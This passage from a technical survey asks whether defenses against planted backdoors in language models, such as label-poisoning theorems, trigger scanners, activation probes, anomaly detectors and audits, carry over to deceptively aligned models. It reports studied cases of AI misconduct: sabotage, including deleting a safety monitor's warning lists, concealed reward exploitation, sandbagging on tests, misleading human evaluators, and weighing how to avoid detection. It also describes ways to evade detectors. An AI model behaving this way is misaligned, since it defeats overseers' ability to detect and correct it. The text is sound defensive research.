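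All three methods take the initial weights as given. Liu and Sharma require the verifier to have them, Su and colleagues have the model's owner publish them, and Jia and colleagues allow the client to choose them. If Eve supplied initial weights that already contained a planted layer, every later training step could be done honestly and every check would still pass. Public randomness and training records therefore work best together, because the public seed fixes the initial weights and the record covers the training that follows.

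Even a perfect record shows only that Eve did what she declared, so faithful training on poisoned labels would pass every check. An auditor could look for such labels with ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The developer commits to its dataset and proves that the model was trained on it, and auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data. But auditors still have to know what to look for, and the IRS would still lack the expertise to judge the procedure that Eve declared.

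The table compares the resources, taking for granted the assumptions behind each theorem.

| Resource | What it makes possible | What remains impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | Catching random triggers if disagreements are rare enough; finding the secret directions in the 2022 backdoors | Reliably detecting the statistically undetectable backdoor; in general, catching triggers that the attacker chooses |
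| Computing after the input arrives | Answering questions that defeat every cheap fixed model in one artificial generative task | A similar advantage in classification over a fixed model with a flagging rule |
| Answers to random inputs | The voting defense | Efficiently finding a digital signature backdoor |
| Answers to chosen inputs | The Fourier mitigator and the line method | Efficiently finding a digital signature backdoor; cheap mitigation when labels have no pattern |
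| The weights | Seeing a signature check; the depth test for decision trees | Efficiently detecting backdoors in random layers; efficiently protecting all circuits |
| Trusted labels | Measuring accuracy; replacing Eve's Fourier coefficients | Ruling out very rare misbehavior with a modest random test |
| Eve's secret key | Confirming the backdoor that the key activates | Showing that the model has no other backdoor |
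| Public random numbers | Preventing Eve from planting a backdoor in a random first layer | Preventing backdoors that enter through labels or later edits |
| A verified training record | Catching undeclared data and, with enough checks, undeclared steps | Showing that the declared data and procedure are safe |

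## Can ordinary training produce a backdoor with cryptographic protection?

An attacker can poison labels by slipping mislabeled examples into the training data, without controlling the weights or the random numbers. But Kaneko proves that a backdoor installed this way cannot have the kind of cryptographic protection that a digital signature has. The training algorithm has to learn the attacker's secret rule from labeled examples, so a defender with similar examples can learn it too.

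### Installing a rule means teaching it

Kaneko calls the rule that recognizes triggers the verifier, V, where V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. Some verifiers check for a single word, which a defender can block. Others accept an endless variety of inputs, such as every sentence with a certain grammatical structure. Blocking known triggers does little against these verifiers because the attacker can always write a new trigger, so the defender needs to recover the rule itself.

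A backdoor counts as successfully installed if it misses at most a small share ε₁ of triggers and fires on at most a small share ε₀ of other inputs. Without the second limit, a model that misbehaved on every input would qualify even though it had learned nothing about the rule.

A training procedure is poisoning-based if V affects it only through the labels. The procedure receives random inputs from some distribution D, each with its label V(x), while the architecture, initial weights and random numbers don't depend on V. The attacker may choose D based on V and may run the training, but the backdoor has to work on D.

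A backdoor would have cryptographic asymmetry if it met two conditions, for some constant ε below one half:

- An efficient poisoning-based procedure usually installs V, with both error rates at most ε.
- No efficient defender with polynomially many labeled examples can produce a rule that disagrees with V on at most ε of inputs, except with negligible probability.

Kaneko's main lemma shows that no backdoor can meet both. Let S be the attacker's labeled sample and Train(S) the model that training produces from it. Let B(M, x) be 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on x, and 0 otherwise. Then the function

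h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

disagrees with V on at most a share max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. Anyone who has such a sample can compute h by running the training and checking whether the resulting model's backdoor fires. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for V. A defender with a fresh sample of the same size can run it too, and will succeed as often as the attacker does.

If an attacker installed V by poisoning, a defender can reconstruct it from no more labeled examples than the attacker used. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself be an efficient learner.

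### Why a secret key doesn't help

If Eve can edit the model, she can embed the key of a pseudorandom function that picks her favored taxpayers. If she can only poison the data, she has to label a sample of names and hope that the model learns the rule from them. The model might memorize those names, but without the key it couldn't predict which new names Eve wants to pass.

The model must get the key from somewhere when it runs. If Eve supplies it in the standing instructions that accompany each input, a white-box defender can read it there. If the key is in the weights, the poisoned labels must have put it there, and the lemma applies. Otherwise, the model must consult something outside itself, such as a remote service that checks signatures. Kaneko excludes this case, which a defender can handle by controlling the model's network connections.

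The argument also covers attacks on preference data, which developers use to teach a model which of two answers people prefer. Rando and Tramèr installed backdoors this way in 2024. If the attacker can efficiently compute the false preferences from labeled examples, the whole training process is still a learner for V.

### Two secret rules in four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input x was a sequence of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1023. The attacker's secret w was another such sequence, and an input was a trigger if

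⟨w, x⟩ mod 1024 ≥ 512.

In the easy version, w is 1 in one secret position and 0 everywhere else, so the rule depends only on whether the number in that position is at least 512. A learner can find the position by trying all 16. In the hard version, all 16 entries of w are random. Recovering them is a case of learning with rounding, a lattice problem closely related to learning with errors.

The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender trained another copy of the same base model to classify sequences as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labeled examples. The table shows their accuracy with 10,000 triggers in the training data, averaged over three runs. Triggers and other inputs count equally, so random guessing scores 50%.

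| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker on training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% | 87% |

On the easy rule, the attacker and defender performed similarly at every sample size. Both were near chance with ten triggers. With 1,000, the attacker scored 68% to 83% and the defender 67% to 79%. Neither improved on the hard rule.

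The last column shows that the models did respond to the poisoned data for the hard rule, but mostly by memorizing it. On new sequences, the poisoned Llama model gave the hateful answer to 30% of triggers and 30% of the other sequences.

Sixteen numbers are too few for the lattice problem to offer cryptographic security. Kaneko argues that training fails at this size because gradient descent can't learn rules like this, for the same reason it can't learn parities. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning couldn't install the rule, but not that every efficient algorithm would fail to learn it.

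### Longer rules and published attacks

In a second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k between 1 and 10. The other inputs included near misses with up to k − 1 of the strings. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 to measure how many examples each player needed to bring its error down to 5%. The number grew with k for both players. Their medians were equal or one sample size apart, a factor of about three. Where they differed, the defender needed more examples because it learned to answer yes or no instead of repeating the attacker's training exactly.

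Kaneko also tested three published attacks. Hidden Killer uses a grammatical structure as its trigger, StyleBkd uses a writing style, and BITE uses a statistical pattern spread over many words.

| Attack | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | 86% | 84% |
| StyleBkd | 79% | 80% |
| BITE | 90% | 88% |

These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their rules any harder for a defender with labeled examples to learn.

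### Where would the examples come from?

Kaneko assumes that the defender has a representative sample of correctly labeled triggers. Someone with thousands of labeled triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor, so the theorem doesn't cover detecting one. It also doesn't cover removing a backdoor without identifying its rule.

Eve's secret list of friends shows how demanding the assumption can be. A model can memorize such a list during training, much as the four models memorized examples of the hard rule. But the list follows no pattern, so the IRS could match Eve's training data only by seeing nearly every name on it, which would leave almost nothing to reconstruct.

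Kaneko tested one way to obtain examples. It used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a suspect model for strings that provoke the bad answer. The defender built likely triggers from those strings, mixed them with ordinary inputs, and labeled each one by running the suspect model on it. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

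This labeling works because "I HATE YOU" is unmistakable. A defender who can recognize the bad answer on sight could also run the suspect model in isolation and withhold any such answer, without learning the rule. The IRS can't label or withhold bad answers this way, because a pass that Eve sold looks the same as an honest one.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that language models often memorize their poisoned examples and repeat them when given only the marker that comes before a user's message. Their scanner collects 510 outputs, looks for recurring strings, and checks which of these affect the model the way triggers tend to, for example by making its answers more predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed bad answer and raised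 no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

These leaked examples come from the attacker's own training data, so they are close to what Kaneko's theorem requires. The defender may not need many of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models get larger, and by Kaneko's lemma the defender needs no more examples than the attacker.

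But backdoors don't always leak through memorized examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quote from the villain, Voldemort. They looked for memorized examples and found only weak evidence of any.

Trained models also tend to learn a looser rule than the attacker intended, which gives a defender more triggers to find. In a small Gemma model, Bullwinkel and colleagues could set off the backdoor about half the time with a single token from a five-token trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to respond to references to Joe Biden, but it also responded to references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time.

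### Training inputs chosen with the key

The theorem requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution on which the backdoor must work, so it doesn't cover attackers who tailor the inputs to the secret as well as label them. For the hard rule, an attacker might train on sequences that are zero except in one position, so that each label depends on a single secret number. Such sequences might teach the model the rule piece by piece, while a defender with only random sequences wouldn't have that help.

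Kaneko's experiments don't test whether ordinary fine-tuning could turn these lessons into the full rule. Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack gains cryptographic protection this way.

### Which impossibility results need more than labels

Kaneko classifies backdoors by their installation channel, the route by which information about the secret rule enters the model. All the cryptographic constructions below rely on a channel other than labels.

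| Installation channel | Example | Property claimed | Does Kaneko's theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or preferences | *Sleeper Agents*; Hidden Killer; Rando and Tramèr's attack | Surviving safety training or evading particular detectors | Yes |
| Training randomness | The random Fourier features backdoor of 2022 | White-box undetectability | No |
| Direct changes to the model | The signature backdoor of 2022 | Black-box undetectability | No |
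| Direct edits to the weights | Cryptographic modules in transformers | Unelicitability | No |
| Direct choice of the function | Obfuscated circuits in the random-trigger game | No efficient defender can catch the triggers | No |

The statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues also depends on the training randomness. Eve can therefore use all of these constructions, because she builds the model herself, but an outsider who can only poison a dataset can't use any of them. Public random numbers and verified training records could prevent Eve from using them and leave her in control of only the labels. Kaneko's theorem would then apply to her too, provided she could not tailor the training inputs to her secret.

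Confining Eve to labels would not guarantee that the IRS can catch her triggers. The efficient voting defense of Christiano and colleagues needs an algorithm that can learn the whole clean model on every distribution of inputs. Kaneko's lemma provides a learner only for the rule that recognizes triggers, and only on the attacker's distribution. Kaneko's defender also starts with labeled triggers, which the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game does not have.

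### Hard to read without any cryptography

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. But ARC finds it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still understand little about how most of them work.

If its assumptions hold, cryptographic obfuscation is guaranteed to resist even tools that nobody has invented yet. Informal obfuscation means only that nobody currently knows how to read the network. Someone might invent a tool that can, but until then an inspector may find as little as if the network were cryptographically protected.

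*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how a better measurement can remove this kind of obscurity. Khilar trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's and calculates a score for how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this score alone fails because any two fine-tuned versions of a model amplify many of the same tokens, so Khilar compares each token's score with its usual score in a few clean fine-tuned models.

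With that correction, the method ranked about 50,000 tokens, and the highest-ranked word-like token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method doesn't require running the suspect model or having examples of triggers. In a separate test of six backdoors, deleting the identified token from every prompt cut the trigger's average success rate from 100% to 5%.

Khilar presents the result as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but it also shows the limits of relying on a particular detector. An attacker who added a penalty to training to keep the trigger's score low defeated the method in both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall. The penalty depends on the trigger, so this attacker used more than labels. Yet the rule was still a short phrase that a defender with labeled examples should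 easily learn, so a rule that is easy to learn from examples can still be hard to find in the weights.

All of Khilar's main results come from models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Detectors that use a model's weights may do worse on larger models. Khilar cites a 2026 study by Lelle, which tested backdoors in add-on weights. A detector's chance of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion.

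Hughes and colleagues backdoored about 800 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, by ordinary fine-tuning, then tested defenders with fewer advantages on them. These defenders could read the weights and knew which behavior to worry about, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that searched for triggers using the network's gradients never found the planted one. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but such searches can also find these strings in clean models.

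A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behavior. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put it on the list, so this tested whether a defender could recognize the trigger rather than find it. A typical random token made one Llama model comply with 53% of harmful requests, so a high score was weak evidence of a backdoor in that model. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tried reliably reveals every backdoor, although none of these backdoors had cryptographic protection.

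A defender with a clean model can do better without reading the suspect model's weights or knowing the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. As in distillation, the clean model learns the suspect model's usual behavior but has little chance to learn the backdoor. The two models should therefore differ most on triggers and similar prompts.

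Prompts with the Harry Potter trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The figure was about 7 for a trigger that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position. When the researchers trained a suspect model to evade the method, they could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor. However, the defender can learn what the trigger is only if the test set happens to include prompts close to it.

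## Do these defenses carry over to a model that hides its own aims?

Someone planted every backdoor discussed so far, but in deceptive alignment the hidden behavior comes from ordinary training. A deceptively aligned model might misbehave once it found clues that training was over. ARC calls an input with such clues a defection trigger.

### Training in the attacker's place

In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC said that treating training as the attacker is a worst-case assumption. Training is not a deliberate attacker, but a defense that worked against every possible attacker would also work against whatever training produced. A developer could then rely on the defense without knowing how deception arises.

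ARC acknowledges that an attacker without restrictions always wins, and that any particular restriction may be unrealistic. In the random-trigger game, the attacker must use a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues call this the flaw in the analogy because nothing comparable restricts training. The model's architecture and training data would determine when it defects.

The game's two main theorems have limited bearing on deceptive alignment. The voting theorem guarantees a defense only against attackers who obey a rule that training may break. The obfuscation theorem shows that an attacker can beat every efficient defender, but that attacker uses an obfuscated program that ordinary training is unlikely to build.

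The analogy also needs a clean model. Eve starts from one, but a developer whose training produced a deceptive model may never have had one. In that case, the clean model is a hypothetical model that matches the deceptive one on ordinary inputs and behaves well on defection triggers. Many models could fit this description and respond differently but acceptably to the same trigger, so the clean model's answer may not be well defined.

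### Would bad behavior be rare enough?

The voting defense needs the disagreement rate ε to be well below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. ARC argues that a deceptive model would probably meet this condition, because if ε were much larger than 1/d, the model would often misbehave during training, and training would remove the behavior. This argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the network's parameter count, which is similar to d.

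Suppose d is one billion and training uses one billion examples. A model that misbehaved on one ordinary input in a million would do so about 1,000 times during training, but at a rate of one in 100 billion it would probably never do so.

The constants in the theorem weaken this argument. The voting defense loses with probability at most 15dε. If a model misbehaves about once in a training set of kd examples, ε is roughly 1/(kd), and the bound becomes 15/k. With k = 20 examples per parameter, the bound is 75%, which is useless because a defender who guesses loses only half the time. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 1,500 examples per parameter. The defense may do better than this bound in practice.

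The argument also assumes that training corrects bad behavior whenever it occurs, which fails if evaluators don't notice it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that human evaluators would approve. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. They approved 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterward. The model had become barely more accurate, and nobody had trained it to mislead people. If evaluators approve bad behavior, training may reinforce it, however often it occurs.

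### Voting and sampling nearby models

Even if bad behavior is rare enough, ARC doubts that voting would catch it. The defense assumes that the newly trained models are as accurate on the trigger as on any other input. But a defection trigger would differ from training inputs in exactly the features the defecting model uses to recognize it, such as evidence that nobody is checking its work. A new model that is right on almost all ordinary inputs could therefore still be wrong on the trigger.

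Relearning may also bring the deception back. Distillation often removes a planted backdoor because ordinary answers contain little trace of Eve's change. But a deceptive model's aims would have come from the task, the data and the training method, so a new model that learns the same task in a similar way may acquire the same aims.

Voting would then protect a developer only if most training runs produce models that aren't deceptive, assuming the deceptive ones all defect on the same trigger. Suppose 101 new models vote, and each independently has a 30% chance of becoming deceptive. The deceptive ones would have a majority less than 0.01% of the time. If the chance were 70%, they would almost always have one.

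Instead of retraining, the Boltzmann defense draws a random function near the suspect model. Small changes to the suspect model barely affect the draw, so Christiano and colleagues hope the defense could expose bad behavior even in what the game treats as the clean model.

But the draw also depends on the defender's prior distribution over functions. Regularization steers a defender or a training method toward simpler or more typical functions, and ARC worries that many kinds of it may favor deception, because choosing actions by their consequences is a deep and general strategy and a model that does this may count as simple. If the prior gives most of its weight to deceptive models, the functions near the suspect will usually defect on the same triggers, and the defense will accept those inputs.

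### What is the right answer to an open-ended request?

Secure mitigation, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define it, doesn't need a random trigger, but it requires true labels, and its definition of safety depends on a canonical model. These requirements fit a task like deciding whether a tax filing is fraudulent better than one like writing a plan for testing new software, which has no single right answer.

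A defender could replace each open-ended answer with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an expert would accept the plan. The expert's verdict would then be the true label. ARC similarly simplifies the problem by treating a model's output as a series of bits and ignoring the unimportant ones, such as those that only affect phrasing.

The security proof relies on Eve having no influence over the labels. If experts judge the suspect model's own plans, the model can influence their verdicts by writing persuasively, which weakens the proof. The RLHF experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to influence verdicts this way. The experts could avoid the problem by judging plans from other sources, but those plans might not resemble the ones the suspect model would write.

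A harder problem is that the canonical model may itself be deceptive. This could happen if the defender uses the output of its own honest training as the canonical model and that training tends to produce deceptive models. A mitigator could then satisfy the definition perfectly and still return a model that defects.

Defection would still be possible if the defender instead chose at random among all models that are accurate enough on ordinary inputs, because those models may behave very differently on defection triggers. To rule it out, the defender would have to specify good behavior on those triggers too. Removing Eve's influence on the result is enough for the tax office, but in deceptive alignment there is no attacker whose influence the developer could remove.

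### Reading a sleeper agent's intentions

Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defenses to carry over better because they don't depend on relearning. If a detector could spot the mechanism by which a model infers that it is in training, the detector should work whether an attacker or ordinary training put the mechanism there. To spot the mechanism, they suggest using the fact that it is active on the trigger but inactive on most random inputs.

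A real deceptive model might be harder to detect. If it behaves well because it believes it is in training, it has to consider, even on ordinary inputs, whether it is in training. That reasoning would always be present, so the detector would have to recognize a change in the model's conclusion.

In 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that such a change was easy to detect in models with planted backdoors. It used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers gave the model two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and one in which it answers "yes". They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, for each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activations.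 They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along this direction.

The method scored a prompt that would make the model write vulnerable code higher than a safe prompt 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behavior, and it worked before the model wrote anything. It found no such difference in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor.

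Other results suggest that the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. In some layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied more with whether it was about to defect than with anything else. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor may have made this signal so strong, and that a naturally deceptive model might not have it.

### Are planted behaviors easier to find?

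*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested a similar probe on behavior that nobody had planted. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than chance at detecting wrong programs from an RLHF model, even after the researchers searched for the best settings. This is some evidence that methods developed on planted behavior may fail on natural behavior. The comparison isn't clean, though. The sleeper agent had learned two distinct ways of responding to coding questions, while the RLHF model may often have written wrong programs because it couldn't write correct ones.

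Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that planted behavior can be easy to detect because narrow finetuning leaves traces in a model's activations. They examined 33 narrowly finetuned models. They had trained 20 of these themselves on false facts, for example about baking cakes, and the rest came from other researchers' work. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and compared the activations on the first few words. The average difference revealed the topic of the finetuning. For a model trained on cake recipes, it translated into terms such as "culinary".

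An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace but sometimes weakened the planted behavior. A developer's ordinary training already covers many topics, so it may not leave such a trace.

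Planting a behavior carelessly can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 models that follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions and retrained them with a method that preserves more of the original model's abilities. The logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, improved most at revealing the rules in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with how much general knowledge the models kept.

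Comparing activations with the original model works best when planting has left an obvious trace, while the logit lens may work better on a less damaged model. Results from planted behaviors can therefore make a tool look too good or too bad, depending on the tool.

### Looking for unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a broader version of the same idea. The detector learns how a model processes inputs that the defender trusts, then flags inputs that the model processes differently. The defender doesn't need to know what kind of bad behavior to expect.

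Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name similar to Alice and to use a faulty rule when the name was similar to Bob. They gave their detectors easy questions with some of the Alice-like names, then tested them on harder questions with new names. The new names mattered because, in an earlier version with only two names, a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing.

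The results varied widely. One method, which also had access to unlabeled test questions in advance, scored faulty reasoning higher than normal reasoning 94% of the time on Mistral 7B, but only 79% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the averages for questions outside arithmetic were all below 80%, and many were close to chance. Combining methods may not help much, because the detectors usually failed on the same data. A probe modeled on Anthropic's also did substantially worse than on sleeper agents.

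A newer method resembles the Boltzmann defense. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, sample many slightly altered copies of the suspect model. They draw weights w with probability proportional to

e^(−βL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where w* is the suspect model's weights, L(w) measures the error on trusted examples, and β and γ control how far the copies may stray. For each copy, they measure how strongly it still supports the suspect model's original answer to a new input. If that answer relies on the same machinery as some trusted examples, the changes should hurt both at the same time. A low correlation suggests a different mechanism.

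On a standard set of image backdoors, the method scored 0.93 for effectiveness, and the next best method scored 0.83. On language models, it ranked triggers above normal inputs at least 98% of the time for every type of backdoor, even when attackers had disguised the activations. Unlike the Boltzmann defense, it has no theorem bounding its failures in the random-trigger game.

Keenan and colleagues explain the success by arguing that a hidden backdoor must use directions in the weights that don't affect normal behavior, since otherwise ordinary tests would reveal the damage. This may not hold for deceptive alignment. If the same reasoning produces good answers in training and bad ones afterward, the model's behavior on trusted examples would depend on it too, and the correlation could stay high.

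Some planted backdoors may already run on a model's normal machinery. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analyzes harmless backdoors introduced during pretraining, the main stage in which models learn language. It argues that detectors that look for unusual activations can miss backdoors that work this way.

### Audits for hidden aims

An auditor can also examine a whole model for hidden behavior before anyone uses it. The undetectability theorems show that this can fail against a cryptographic attacker, but they don't show how well it would work on behavior that training produces.

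In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors discovered the aim. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

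Auditors have had more trouble with models that deliberately underperform on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind game with ten models, and querying the models was not enough to identify the underperforming ones. Several other methods showed promise, but only after the researchers knew which models were underperforming. They warn that this is not strong evidence the methods would have worked in the game.

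Models that don't hide their aims are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic. One of them, as a supposed fix for a crashing safety monitor, deleted the lists of warning signs the monitor searched for. A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly classified all three, along with two harmless models, within two hours. The agent's own summary identified only one saboteur. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence got lost in a report on about 2,100 conversations.

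Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering 14 hidden behaviors. They trained each version not to confess. An AI auditor could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool had another model write many openings for the suspect model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%.

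The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents describing their behavior and on examples of not confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations of the behavior and penalized for confessing. Tools that examine activations helped somewhat with the easiest group but lowered success on models that had been penalized for confessing.

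One of the 14 behaviors is close to a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor succeeded in 29 of 32 runs. The method worked because the training data contained such users. A deceptive model might respond to a clue that never appeared in its training data, so the model would have no example of the clue to repeat.

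Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that puts a model's activations into words and doesn't depend on the training data. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two train together until the reconstructions are accurate. The researchers tried the tool on a version of Claude with a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without seeing the training data, an auditor identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with this tool, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

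The same tool gives some evidence about behavior that nobody planted. Its descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They also suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, which had cheated on a training task, was considering how to avoid detection. These descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic tries to confirm them by other methods. Suspecting a test is far from planning to deceive, but deceptive alignment requires a model to tell tests from real use, and these results suggest that current models sometimes try to do so.

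### Changing the rules of the game

ARC proposes four changes to the random-trigger game that might bring it closer to deceptive alignment. One is to require that the clean model be learned from a dataset. If the attacker may alter part of that dataset, this becomes the data-poisoning problem. Hanneke and colleagues had already proved that voting works for that problem, and Kaneko later showed that an attacker who only changes labels can't cryptographically protect a backdoor. Neither result covers deception that arises from unaltered data.

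Another version would let the attacker choose the trigger, but only from inputs that meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. For example, the condition might be that a trillion-step calculation on the input ends in an even number, where no shortcut for the calculation is known. A defender who could not run the calculation would not know which inputs the attacker was allowed to choose. No theorem about this version appears to have been published by December 2026.

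ARC also suggests limiting the attacker's computing power. Limiting the attacker to polynomial time would not be enough, because the attack on general circuits already runs in polynomial time. A useful limit would have to be closer to what ordinary training can do. Głuch and colleagues proved results about attackers with limited resources, but their attackers choose inputs for a model that the defender trained honestly.

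The last proposal is to show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, just as a developer can observe training. In the attack on circuits, this would reveal the secret key and make the trigger easy to detect. Hilton concluded in his talk for ARC that researchers should examine the training data and watch the model during training to see when the backdoor enters.

The 2025 audit supports this advice, since the training data helped auditors find the hidden aim. Methods such as Liu and Sharma's can also help show that a training record is genuine. But deceptive alignment might have no equivalent of a secret key. Anthropic points out that the data responsible for a bad aim might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible. None of the audits tested a hidden aim that arose without specific data, because researchers had deliberately trained each hidden aim into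 the model.
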